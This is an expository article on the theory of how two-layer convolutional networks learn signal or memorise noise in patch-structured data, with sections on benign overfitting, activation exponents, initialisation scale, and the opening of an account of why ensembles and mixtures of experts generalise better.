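# How neural networks learn features from patch-structured data, and why ensembles and mixtures of experts can generalise better than single networks

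## Patches, features and the models compared

Feature-learning theory for patch-structured data is a branch of the mathematical study of neural networks that models an input, usually an image, as a list of small pieces. A few of these pieces carry information about the class, and the rest are noise. Such data is simple enough that researchers can follow training step by step and prove whether a network learns to rely on the informative pieces or on accidents of its training examples. They have used such proofs to give different explanations of why two common ways of combining networks, ensembles and mixtures of experts, can classify new data better than a single network does. An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks, while a mixture of experts sends each input to one or a few of its networks.

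### Why perfect training accuracy settles so little

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every possible input. A standard dataset for testing classifiers is CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as cars, cats and ships. A learning algorithm receives some of these images with their labels and returns a classifier. The classifier's training error is the share of those images that it mislabels. The practical aim is a low probability of mislabelling a new image from the same source. Nobody can compute that probability directly, so practitioners estimate it by the test error, which is the share of mistakes on images held back from training, and say that a classifier generalises if its test error is low.

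A network can have zero training error and still do no better than chance on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks of similar size on CIFAR-10. An Inception network (a convolutional design, explained below) with 1.65 million adjustable weights labelled every training image correctly and about 86% of new ones. A plain fully connected network with 1.74 million weights also labelled every training image correctly, but only 52 to 53% of new ones. When all the training labels were replaced with random ones, the Inception network still fitted them perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 9.8%, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

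So we can't predict which network will generalise from its training error or its number of weights. Classical statistical learning theory doesn't help much either. It bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the whole class of functions that a network can represent, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. A class that fits random labels has so much capacity that the bound is vacuous.

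Researchers disagree about how deep the puzzle goes. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a 150th-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher-order terms also fits pure noise and still describes structured data reasonably well. He argues that decades-old bounds, which weigh each function by a prior preference instead of measuring the whole class, cover both cases. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, are less satisfied with explanations that appeal to a preference for simple functions. In their view, these explanations rest on an unargued assumption, because no theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation. They also note that the classical guarantee covers every possible data distribution. A very flexible class might still do well on a restricted family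 of distributions that suits it.

The patch theories start from that last possibility. They fix one family of distributions, fix one training procedure, and work out what happens.

### An image as a list of patches

A photograph of a car can be cut into equal squares, called patches. One patch shows part of a wheel, another a headlight, and many show road or sky. Each patch is written as a vector $x_p$ of $d$ numbers, and the whole input is the list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_P)$. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, give the example of a 64×64 image cut into squares of 4×4 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, this makes 256 patches of 48 numbers each.

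A feature is a direction $v$ in this 48-dimensional space whose presence carries information, usually about the class. One direction might represent "wheel" and another "headlight". A signal patch contains a feature of the input's true class, so it looks like $x_p = z v + \xi$, where $z$ is the strength of the feature and $\xi$ is small random noise. A noise patch has nothing to do with the label, and most of the theories draw it from a Gaussian distribution. Some inputs also contain feature noise, which is a feature that belongs to another class. Allen-Zhu and Li's example is a headlight that resembles a cat's eye.

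Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* that this data model is motivated by real images, where only some patches bear on the class. It is still a severe simplification, because real backgrounds aren't Gaussian and can be weak evidence of the class, as a road is for a car.

### The network

Almost every result on patches concerns some version of one small model, the two-layer convolutional network:

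$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a_r \sum_{p=1}^{P} \sigma(\langle w_r, x_p \rangle).$$

Each $w_r$ is a filter, a vector with as many entries as a patch. The inner product $\langle w_r, x_p \rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the patch points in the filter's direction and zero when the two are perpendicular, so a filter that points along the wheel direction acts as a wheel detector. The activation $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the number $a_r$ determines whether filter $r$ counts for or against a class. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the sign of $f(x)$ is the prediction. With more classes, the network computes one such sum per class and predicts the class with the largest sum.

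The best-known activation is the ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. The patch theories mostly use activations that are flatter near zero. Cao and colleagues raise the ReLU to a power $q > 2$. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) uses the cube $z^3$. Allen-Zhu and Li use a smoothed ReLU that behaves like a fourth power for small inputs and like a straight line for large ones.

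Suppose that one patch gives an inner product of 1 with the wheel filter, while each of 256 patches adds a stray 0.05. Without any activation, the stray terms add up to 12.8, far more than the wheel's 1. If each term is cubed before adding, the stray terms total only 0.032, while the wheel's term is still 1. A linear classifier fails on Allen-Zhu and Li's data for essentially this reason.

The formula describes a sum-over-patches network, which applies the same function to each patch and adds the results. The position of a patch makes no difference, which is convenient, but patches also can't interact. The score for a wheel next to a headlight is the score for the wheel plus the score for the headlight, and no choice of weights can make one patch's contribution depend on another patch. This limitation will matter a great deal for mixtures of experts.

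### Gradient descent, and when an example stops mattering

Training begins with random filters, usually small Gaussian vectors, and repeatedly changes them so as to reduce a loss. For a training example with label $y$, define the margin $m = y f(x)$. It is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the network is more confident. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Gradient descent computes how the average loss over the $n$ training examples changes with each filter and takes a small step, of size $\eta$, in the direction that lowers it:

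$$w_r \leftarrow w_r + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1 + e^{m_i}} \; y_i a_r \sum_{p=1}^{P} \sigma'(\langle w_r, x_{i,p} \rangle)\, x_{i,p}.$$

Here $x_{i,p}$ is patch $p$ of example $i$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation. Each training step adds to every filter a weighted sum of patches from the training data, including both signal and noise patches. Cao and colleagues use this to decompose each filter exactly. The slope $\sigma'$ is larger for patches to which the filter already responds, so small differences in response at random initialisation tend to grow.

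The factor on which most of the later arguments turn is $1/(1+e^{m})$, the weight of an example in the update.

| Margin $m$ | Loss | Weight $1/(1+e^m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0067 |

An example that the network already classifies with a large margin contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 training photographs have margin 5 and the other 100 have margin 0. The 900 have a combined weight of about 6 in the gradient, and the 100 have a combined weight of 50, so a tenth of the data supplies roughly nine tenths of the total weight. If the 900 contain a useful feature that the network hasn't learned yet, they now provide very little gradient for learning it. The network may then fit the other 100 by memorising their noise, which doesn't help on new examples.

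With more than two classes, practitioners use the cross-entropy loss. It turns the class scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The weight on the true class's filters is then one minus the probability the network gives that class. For two classes, this reduces to the formula above, with the difference between the two scores as the margin.

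### Feature learning and the kernel regime

None of this would be worth tracking if the filters hardly moved, and under some conditions they hardly do. Write $W$ for all the weights together and $W_0$ for their random starting values. If training changes the weights very little, then

$$f(x; W) \approx f(x; W_0) + \langle \nabla_W f(x; W_0),\, W - W_0 \rangle.$$

The gradient on the right depends only on the starting weights, so it is a fixed, random list of features of $x$, and training only chooses how to weigh them. This is the kernel regime, also called lazy training or the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In feature learning, by contrast, the filters move towards the features in the data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the definition of feature learning is much debated, but everyone agrees that, at a minimum,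 the values inside the network for a given input must change from initialisation. The patch theories prove the more specific result that a filter's inner product with a feature grows large.

The regime a network ends up in depends on scale. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying a model's output by a large constant, with its initial output at zero, makes almost any smooth model lazy, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the data. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes how wide networks can be tuned along a single range from kernel behaviour to full feature learning, according to how far their internal values move. Full feature learning requires small initial outputs.

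Chizat and colleagues also compared normal and lazy training on CIFAR-10. A widened ResNet (another convolutional design) reached 91.0% test accuracy with normal training and 56.7% in the lazy regime. For a VGG-11 network the figures were 89.7% and 61.7%. These gaps probably overstate the disadvantage of fixed features, because the lazy networks also fitted their training data badly (55% and 61%), and a different method with fixed random features had reached 84.2%, though that is still below both normally trained networks. Simon and colleagues add that linearised models often overestimate how much data a network needs, but they also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models happens close to the kernel regime. Kernel theory is therefore useful in some cases, but it can't describe how a network learns features such as wheels.

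### Averaging networks, or choosing among them

An ensemble, in the sense used here, is the plain average

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} f_\ell(x)$$

of $L$ networks with the same architecture, which have trained separately on the same data and differ only in their random starting weights. Every member processes every input.

A mixture of experts has $M$ sub-networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the experts, together with a router, a trained function that chooses among them. In the version of Chen and colleagues, the router gives expert $j$ the score $h_j(x) = \sum_p \langle \theta_j, x_p \rangle$, where $\theta_j$ is a trained vector. Only the expert with the highest score runs, and the output is

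$$F(x) = \pi_{s}(x)\, f_{s}(x), \qquad s = \arg\max_j h_j(x), \qquad \pi_j(x) = \frac{e^{h_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{h_i(x)}}.$$

The factor $\pi_s$ is positive, so it scales the chosen expert's output without changing the predicted class. Other versions run a few experts on each input or route each patch separately.

Suppose three networks give $+3$, $-1$ and $-1$ on an image whose true label is $+1$. Their average is about $+0.33$, so the ensemble is right even though two of its members are wrong. A mixture with the same outputs is right only if the router picks the first network. But the mixture runs one network instead of three, and its experts train together, with the router assigning examples to them, so each can specialise.

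Ensembles and mixtures of experts also differ in what they can represent. Chen and colleagues remark that an average of sum-over-patches networks is itself a sum-over-patches network, because one can average the functions first and then apply the result to each patch. Averaging therefore can't remove the limitation that patches never interact, but a router can, because it adds up evidence from all the patches before selecting the function to apply to each one.

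The two best-known theories differ on why a single network falls short. A single network with two filters per class could label all of Allen-Zhu and Li's data correctly, but gradient descent doesn't find such a network. No single sum-over-patches network does well on the clustered data of Chen and colleagues, whatever its weights.

### Notation and origins

A statement holds "with high probability" if its chance of failing, over the random data and starting weights, shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. $O(y)$ means at most a constant times $y$, $\Omega(y)$ means at least a constant times $y$, and $\Theta(y)$ means both. A tilde, as in $\tilde{O}(y)$, hides logarithmic factors. We can tell from theorems in this notation how quantities scale, but usually not whether ten classes or a hundred count as many.

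This line of work took shape around 2020. An earlier paper, *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate* (2019), studied data with one pattern that is easy to memorise and another that generalises, where the learning rate determines which the network learns first. In Allen-Zhu and Li's December 2020 paper on ensembles, the deciding factor is the random starting weights. In 2022 Cao and colleagues analysed the simplest case, with one signal patch and one noise patch, and Chen and colleagues analysed mixtures of experts. The simplest case is covered first below, then two features per class with ensembles and distillation, and then clustered data, where the router is introduced.

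## One signal patch and one noise patch: learning or memorising

Cao and colleagues used the simplest patch model, with one signal patch and one noise patch per input, to find out when gradient descent learns the signal and when it memorises the noise. The outcome depends on the number of training examples, the SNR and the exponent in the activation. They compare how fast the network learns the signal with how fast it memorises the noise early in training. Theories of ensembles and experts use similar comparisons.

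### Two ways to fit the training data

Fix a vector $\mu$ with $d$ entries. Each label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One of the two patches, at random, is $y\mu$, so the signal patch points along $\mu$ in one class and in the opposite direction in the other. The other patch is a Gaussian vector $\xi$ with standard deviation $\sigma_p$ in every direction perpendicular to $\mu$, and no component along $\mu$. The noise has the same distribution in both classes, which is an assumption that matters later. In high dimension the length of $\xi$ is close to $\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, so

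$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma_p\sqrt{d}}.$$

A classifier based on $\mu$ makes no mistakes on this data. But if $d$ is larger than the number of training examples $n$, a classifier that uses only the noise patches can also label every training example correctly, even though it does no better than guessing on new examples. Since both classifiers fit the training data perfectly, accuracy on new examples depends on which one gradient descent reaches.

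This section uses the two-layer convolutional network introduced above. It has $R$ filters $w_{j,r}$ for each class $j \in \{+1, -1\}$, fixed output weights $j/R$ and the activation $\sigma(z) = \max(0,z)^q$ with $q>2$. Training changes only the filters, whose entries start as independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

Let $g_i = 1/(1+e^{m_i})$ be the weight of example $i$ in the gradient, where $m_i$ is its margin. Example $i$ consists of the patches $y_i\mu$ and $\xi_i$. A gradient step therefore adds the following to the filter $w = w_{j,r}$:

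$$\frac{\eta}{nR}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big[\sigma'(\langle w, y_i\mu\rangle)\, j\mu \;+\; \sigma'(\langle w, \xi_i\rangle)\, j y_i\, \xi_i\Big].$$

The direction of the first term does not depend on the label $y_i$, because the label enters once through the loss and once through the patch, and these two factors multiply to $y_i^2 = 1$.

Every step adds only multiples of $\mu$ and of the training noise vectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$. So at any time

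$$w_{j,r} = w_{j,r}^{(0)} + j\,\gamma_{j,r}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}.$$

This is the signal-noise decomposition, which replaces a filter's $d$ entries with $n+1$ coefficients that all start at zero. Dividing by squared lengths makes $\gamma$ exactly the change in the filter's response to $j\mu$, and $\rho_i$ approximately the change in its response to the noise patch of example $i$. The network has learned the signal if some $\gamma$ is large and the $\rho_i$ are small, and it has memorised its training set if the $\rho_i$ are large and every $\gamma$ is small.

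Matching terms gives the update rules (dropping the indices $j,r$):

$$\gamma \leftarrow \gamma + \frac{\eta}{nR}\,\|\mu\|^2\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\sigma'(\langle w, y_i\mu\rangle),$$

$$\rho_i \leftarrow \rho_i + j y_i\,\frac{\eta}{nR}\,\|\xi_i\|^2\, g_i\,\sigma'(\langle w, \xi_i\rangle).$$

The first rule sums non-negative terms over the whole training set. A filter for class $+1$ that happens to point slightly towards $\mu$ responds to the signal patch of every example in that class, about half the data, and each of these examples increases $\gamma$. The examples of the other class contain $-\mu$, to which the filter's response is zero, so they don't decrease $\gamma$.

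The second rule has no sum because the vector $\xi_i$ occurs in only one example. Other examples could affect the filter's response to $\xi_i$ if their noise pointed in a similar direction, but independent Gaussian vectors in high dimension are almost perpendicular: with $d = 10{,}000$, the typical cosine between two of them is about 0.01. Since the loss averages over $n$ examples, a noise coefficient receives one example's share of the gradient, while the signal coefficient receives the combined share of about $n/2$ examples. However, the noise patches are usually much longer vectors than the signal, which favours the noise.

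### Which one grows first

At the start the filters are tiny, every margin is close to zero and every $g_i$ is close to $1/2$. Let $A$ be the largest response of any class-$j$ filter to $j\mu$, and let $B$ be the largest response of any such filter to the noise patch of one particular example of class $j$. The slope of the activation is $\sigma'(z) = qz^{q-1}$ for positive $z$. If we drop constant factors, the update rules become

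$$\frac{dA}{dt} \approx \frac{\eta}{R}\,\|\mu\|^2 A^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} \approx \frac{\eta}{nR}\,\sigma_p^2 d\; B^{q-1}.$$

With $q > 2$, a quantity that follows $dA/dt = kA^{q-1}$ stays near its starting value $A_0$ for a long time and then shoots up. It reaches constant size (a size that doesn't shrink as the problem grows) after a time of order $1/(kA_0^{q-2})$. The starting values come from the random filters, which give $A_0 \approx \sigma_0\|\mu\|$ and $B_0 \approx \sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$. Substituting these,

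$$T_{\text{signal}} \approx \frac{R}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|^q}, \qquad T_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{nR}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,(\sigma_p\sqrt{d})^q}, \qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}} \approx n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q.$$

Two of the $q$ powers of the SNR come from the squared patch lengths in the update rules. The other $q-2$ come from the starting responses, because a random filter responds more strongly to a longer patch and a stronger response grows faster.

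With $q=3$ and $n=1000$, an SNR of 0.2 means that the signal patch is five times shorter than the noise patch, and $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3 = 1000 \times 0.008 = 8$. Memorising a noise patch would take about eight times as long as learning the signal, so the network learns the signal first. At an SNR of 0.05 the value is 0.125, and the noise coefficients reach constant size in about an eighth of the time that the signal would need. The two times are equal at an SNR of 0.1. With this activation, halving the SNR means that the network needs eight times as many examples to keep $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ the same.

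These figures only show how the quantities scale. The theorems omit constants and logarithms, and the constants in the proof are large. For $q=3$, Cao and colleagues' sufficient condition for learning the signal requires $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ to exceed $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times several logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. The condition for memorisation requires the inverse of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ to exceed about 213 times similar factors. In both examples, $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is too close to 1 to meet either condition. Proofs of this type usually give much larger constants than necessary, so the real transition is probably much narrower than the gap between the two conditions, but the theorems don't establish where it lies.

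### Small training loss with small or large test loss

The first theorem covers the case $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q = \tilde{\Omega}(1)$. For any target $\epsilon > 0$, with probability at least $1 - 1/d$, gradient descent reaches a network with the following properties within a number of steps that the theorem specifies:

- the largest signal coefficient for each class is of constant size;
- every noise coefficient is still at most of order $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, the size of the random responses at the start;
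- the training loss is at most $\epsilon$, and the test loss is at most $6\epsilon + e^{-n^2}$.

The second theorem covers the opposite case, $n^{-1}\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^{-q} = \tilde{\Omega}(1)$. The training loss again falls to $\epsilon$ or below. For each training example, some filter has a noise coefficient of constant size, but every signal coefficient remains at most of order $\sigma_0\|\mu\|$, the scale of the random responses at initialisation. The test loss stays above 0.1 however small the training loss becomes.

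The literature calls the first outcome benign overfitting and the second harmful overfitting. "Overfitting" here means only that the network fits its training data almost perfectly. In a stricter usage, overfitting is benign if a model fits wrong labels exactly and still predicts well. Cao and colleagues' first theorem doesn't show that, because their data has no wrong labels and the network hardly memorises anything on the benign side of the threshold.

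The second theorem also has a weakness. It concerns the test loss, and a network can have a loss of 0.1 while labelling most new examples correctly but with small margins. (A margin of zero gives a loss of 0.693.) So the theorem does not by itself prove that the network makes many mistakes. Later theorems for closely related models, described below, bound the error.

Both theorems also require a dimension far larger than the number of examples. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) proves benign overfitting even in fixed dimension, but it assumes inputs spread evenly over a sphere and specially designed starting weights.

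### How the proof works

The coefficients are hard to analyse because they all depend on each other. The weight $g_i$ contains the margin of example $i$, which depends on every filter. Cao and colleagues handle this by splitting training into two stages.

The first stage lasts until some coefficient reaches constant size. Until then every margin is bounded, so every $g_i$ lies between two fixed positive numbers. Replacing the $g_i$ by these bounds separates the growth of the signal from the growth of the noise, much as in the rough calculation above. In the signal case, the proof shows that the noise coefficients stay below $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}/2$ up to some time $T^+$, and that the largest signal coefficient reaches 2 before $T^+/2$. The condition on $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ guarantees that the signal coefficient reaches 2 while the noise coefficients are still below their bound.

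In the second stage the margins grow and the weights $g_i$ shrink, so the simplification no longer works. The proof instead compares the network with a fixed reference network $W^*$, whose filters are the starting filters plus a large multiple of $\mu$. If $L$ is the current training loss, each step reduces the squared distance between the network and $W^*$ by at least

$$\eta\,\big[(2q-1)L - \epsilon\big].$$

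A squared distance can't become negative, so the loss can't stay above $\epsilon$ for long.

The same inequality also limits how much the network can memorise from then on. Summing it over the steps of the second stage bounds the sum of the training losses at those steps. The weight $g_i$ is never larger than the loss on example $i$, so the total update to the noise coefficients is also bounded. The proof shows that they stay within twice the limit from the first stage, which is still tiny.

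The argument extends from training loss to test loss because a new example has the same signal patch as the training examples in its class, and with very high probability no filter's response to its noise patch exceeds 1/2. Its margin then differs from that of a well-classified training example by at most 1, which gives the factor 6 in the theorem.

The proof for the memorisation case has the same two stages, but the reference network now consists of the starting filters plus multiples of the training noise vectors. By the time the noise coefficients reach constant size, the signal coefficients have barely moved. The training margins then grow and the weights $g_i$ fall, leaving very little gradient to increase $\gamma$. The memorised noise vectors don't help classify a new example, because its noise is nearly perpendicular to all of them. The new example's margin is at most 1 with probability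 at least one half, which is enough to prove the lower bound on the test loss.

The second theorem holds only if the starting weights lie within a certain range. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025), which studies a privacy-preserving form of gradient descent, uses the same decomposition and explains what the limits do in the memorisation case. The lower limit helps ensure that memorisation dominates. In Cao and colleagues' proof, it makes a filter's random response to $\xi_i$ larger than the disturbance from all the other examples' noise. The upper limit keeps the signal coefficients near their starting size even as the training loss goes to zero.

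### A less steep activation

The threshold depends on $q$. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) studied the same data with a less steep activation, the squared ReLU $\max(0,z)^2$. Both quantities grow exponentially, with rates proportional to $\|\mu\|^2$ and $\sigma_p^2 d/n$, and the threshold becomes $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$, as the earlier formula gives for $q=2$. They prove that below the threshold, gradient descent reaches a network with arbitrarily small training loss but a test error of at least 0.24. The theorem for $q>2$ has no such result about actual misclassifications.

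Their simulations agree with this. With 100 to 700 training examples and SNRs from 0.03 to 0.10, plain gradient descent failed to generalise when the SNR was of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ or lower. In a separate run with $n=200$, $d=2000$, $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\sigma_p=0.5$, the network memorised its data and predicted poorly. In that run $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ was 1.6, slightly above 1, where generalisation is expected, so the constants matter in practice.

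Huang and colleagues also flipped each training label with a small probability at every step, which tests the explanation. If the network has memorised example $i$ and gives it a large margin, the example has a small weight when its label is correct and increases $\rho_i$ only slightly. When the label flips, the weight is close to 1, and the step reduces $\rho_i$ sharply. Occasional flips therefore stop the noise coefficients from growing beyond constant size. The signal coefficient keeps growing because it adds up contributions from the whole training set, where unflipped labels are always in the majority.

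If memorisation prevents the network from learning the signal, limiting it with random label flips should restore generalisation. Below the threshold, training with flips provably reaches a test error of at most $2e^{-Cd/n^2}$ for some constant $C$, while the training loss never becomes small. In the run with 200 examples, the training loss stayed around 0.5 and the test accuracy kept improving. Random flips also helped a VGG-16 network trained on part of CIFAR-10 with noise added to the fine detail of the images, and they helped more as the noise became stronger. This is encouraging, although flipped labels could also help a deep network for other reasons.

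### Ordinary ReLU and wrong labels

Most practical networks use activations closer to the ordinary ReLU, whose slope is 1 for every positive input. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to ReLU in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*. They also flipped each label once, before training, with probability $p$, and let the noise patch have a component along $\mu$. No classifier can have a test error below $p$ on such data, because the labels of new examples are also flipped with probability $p$.

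Their theorem again has two sides. The training loss goes to zero on both, so the network fits the wrong labels too. For constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$:

- if $n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C_1\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at most $p + \exp\!\big(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C_2\sigma_p^4 d)\big)$;
- if $n\|\mu\|^4 \le C_3\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $p + 0.1$.

In terms of the SNR, the deciding quantity is $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$. It looks quite different from $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ because the mechanism is different. With $q>2$, a filter that responds more strongly also grows faster, so whichever coefficient takes off first leaves the other near its starting value. With the ReLU, all filters that respond to a patch at all grow at the same speed. Kou and colleagues show that a filter that responds to the noise patch of an example of its own class continues to do so throughout training. As a result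 the signal and noise coefficients grow together, in a fixed proportion:

$$\gamma = \Theta(\mathrm{SNR}^2)\sum_{i}\rho_i.$$

The threshold follows from this. If the noise coefficients have typical size $\rho$, then $\gamma$ is about $n\rho\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$. On a new example, the filter's response to the unseen noise patch is a sum of about $n$ terms with random signs, each of size about $\rho/\sqrt{d}$, so its typical size is $\rho\sqrt{n/d}$. The signal outweighs the noise if $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is larger than $\sqrt{n/d}$, or equivalently if $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ is larger than 1.

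So a ReLU network can show benign overfitting in the strict sense. It can memorise every training example and still predict well, because what it memorised hardly affects its output on new inputs.

An example with a flipped label pushes the signal coefficient $\gamma$ down instead of up, because its signal patch points the wrong way for that label. With 900 correct and 100 flipped labels, $\gamma$ still grows unless the flipped examples have, on average, more than nine times the weight of the others. That is a real possibility, because we'd expect flipped examples to have small margins.

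Kou and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen in their model if $p$ is small enough. Each training example gets most of its margin from its own memorised noise. If one example's margin grows larger than the others, its weight falls, so its noise coefficient grows more slowly until the others catch up. The margins of any two training examples therefore differ by at most a constant, and their weights by at most a constant factor.

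Experiments tested this on synthetic data with 20 training examples, 10% flipped labels and $\sigma_p = 1$. With $\|\mu\| = 5$ and $d = 100$, where $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma_p^4 d)$ is 125, the test error fell to 0.1, the best possible value, while the training loss went to zero. The gap between the largest and smallest training margins stayed below 6, so it was bounded, as the theorem predicts. But a gap of 6 would allow the weights of two examples to differ by a factor of about 400, and the worst-case argument in the proof would then not cover 10% flipped labels. Presumably the average weights of correctly labelled and flipped examples were much closer together than the largest and smallest weights.

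Changing the activation can reverse the predicted outcome on the same data. The table compares the three thresholds for $n = 1000$, $d = 10^8$ and an SNR of 0.01, ignoring constants, logarithms and the theorems' other conditions.

| Activation | Deciding quantity | Value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0,z)^3$ | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^3$ | 0.001 | high test loss |
| $\max(0,z)^2$ | $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | 0.1 | high test error |
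| $\max(0,z)$ | $n\cdot d\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^4$ | 1,000 | test error near the minimum |

This is somewhat awkward for the patch theories, because most of them use activations that are flat near zero, and their conclusions rely on one coefficient growing quickly while another stays small. Huang and colleagues defend such activations. All these models fix the second layer, whereas in practice both layers train, and a filter's influence then grows with both its own size and the size of its output weight. They expect the squared ReLU to imitate this. The argument is reasonable, but it supports an exponent of 2 better than 3 or 4.

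### The size of the starting weights

The scale $\sigma_0$ of the starting weights cancels out of $n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^q$ because it multiplies the starting responses to signal and noise equally. Within the range that Cao and colleagues allow, smaller starting weights delay the growth of both responses without changing which grows first. With very high probability, the particular random draw of the weights doesn't decide the outcome either, but it can when a class has two features of similar strength.

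The two theorems compared in the table assume different ranges for the starting weights. When the noise patch is longer than the signal, Cao and colleagues require $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt{d}$, the typical response of a random filter to a noise patch, to be at least of order $n/\sqrt{d}$. Kou and colleagues require it to be at most of order $\sqrt{n/d}$. For the numbers in the table these limits are about 0.1 and 0.003, so the two theorems never apply to the same starting weights. Part of the difference between their conclusions could therefore come from the initialisation rather than the activation.

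Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, studied the effect of scale directly. They multiplied a network's output by a constant $c$ and adjusted the learning rate to match, which they show is essentially equivalent to changing the size of the starting weights. A large $c$ brings training closer to the kernel regime, and a small $c$ gives stronger feature learning. They trained a VGG-19 and three ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until each network classified more than 99% of its training images correctly.

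In experiments, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of $c$ and fell on both sides, contrary to the common view that stronger feature learning is always better if training lasts long enough. For one of the networks on CIFAR-100, the best accuracy was 53.57% at the default $c=1$, which practitioners often leave unchanged, and 59.76% at $c=1/16$. On dog pictures made by an image generator, the choice of $c$ mattered more when the pictures varied in more independent ways.

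Their theoretical explanation uses a fully connected two-layer ReLU network and inputs of the form $x = ys + \sigma z$, where $s$ is the signal direction, $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ is now the noise level. The inputs have no patches, so the noise is added directly to the signal. Early in training, each filter turns towards the average of the training inputs in one class. The smaller the starting weights, the longer this phase lasts and the closer the filters come to that average.

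But the average of a finite sample still contains some noise, so it is not exactly $s$. If the starting weights are very small, the filters line up with the sample average so closely that they reproduce its error, which Yeom and colleagues call over-alignment. If the starting weights are large, the filters spread over a wider range of directions, and the bound on the test error grows because the network could have settled on many different solutions. The bound is the sum of these two effects, so it is smallest at an intermediate starting scale. With abundant data, the sample average approaches $s$, over-alignment disappears, and the best starting scale shrinks to zero. In small convolutional networks, the best value of $c$ changed with the size of the training set and the width of the network roughly as predicted.

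The bound assumes that any two training inputs have a positive inner product if they are from the same class and a negative one if they are from different classes. Natural images don't satisfy this assumption, and one step in the argument is an approximation that was checked only numerically. The theory is therefore better read as a plausible account of the image results than as a proof of them. It also describes an error that can't arise from the signal patches in Cao and colleagues' model, because every signal patch in a class is the same vector and averaging even a handful of examples gives the true signal.

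## Two features per class: what a single network misses and an ensemble finds

When each class has a single feature, as in the data of Cao and colleagues, the random starting weights almost never affect what a network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory (ICLR 2023) gives each class two features. The starting weights then determine which of the two a network learns, and networks with different starting weights often learn different ones. Averaging the outputs of several networks can therefore make use of features that individual networks missed.

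In practice, the members of such an ensemble usually all fit the training data perfectly, and their test accuracies are nearly equal. In an example from Microsoft's blog post about the theory, *Three mysteries in deep learning*, ten networks of the same design had a mean accuracy of 81.51% on CIFAR-100 (a dataset like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes), with a standard deviation of 0.16 points. So the ensemble's advantage can't come from good members making up for bad ones.

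Averaging networks reduces mistakes only if some members have information about an input that others lack. The usual explanation is that averaging cancels each network's random errors, but Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a less variable output needn't be more accurate. For example, averaging many untrained networks with random weights lowers the test loss, because the cross-entropy loss is convex, but accuracy stays at chance.

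### Four features and two classes

Their introductory example has two classes and four features. The features $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ belong to class 2. We can think of class 1 as cars, $v_1$ as headlights and $v_2$ as wheels. Of the examples in class 1,

- 80% contain both $v_1$ and $v_2$ with strength 1;
- 10% contain only $v_1$, with strength 1;
- 10% contain only $v_2$, with strength 1.

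Every example also contains feature noise, which is one feature of the other class with strength 0.1. Class 2 has the same structure with the roles of the features exchanged. The 80% are multi-view examples and the remaining 20% are single-view examples, such as a car that faces the camera and may show its headlights but no wheels.

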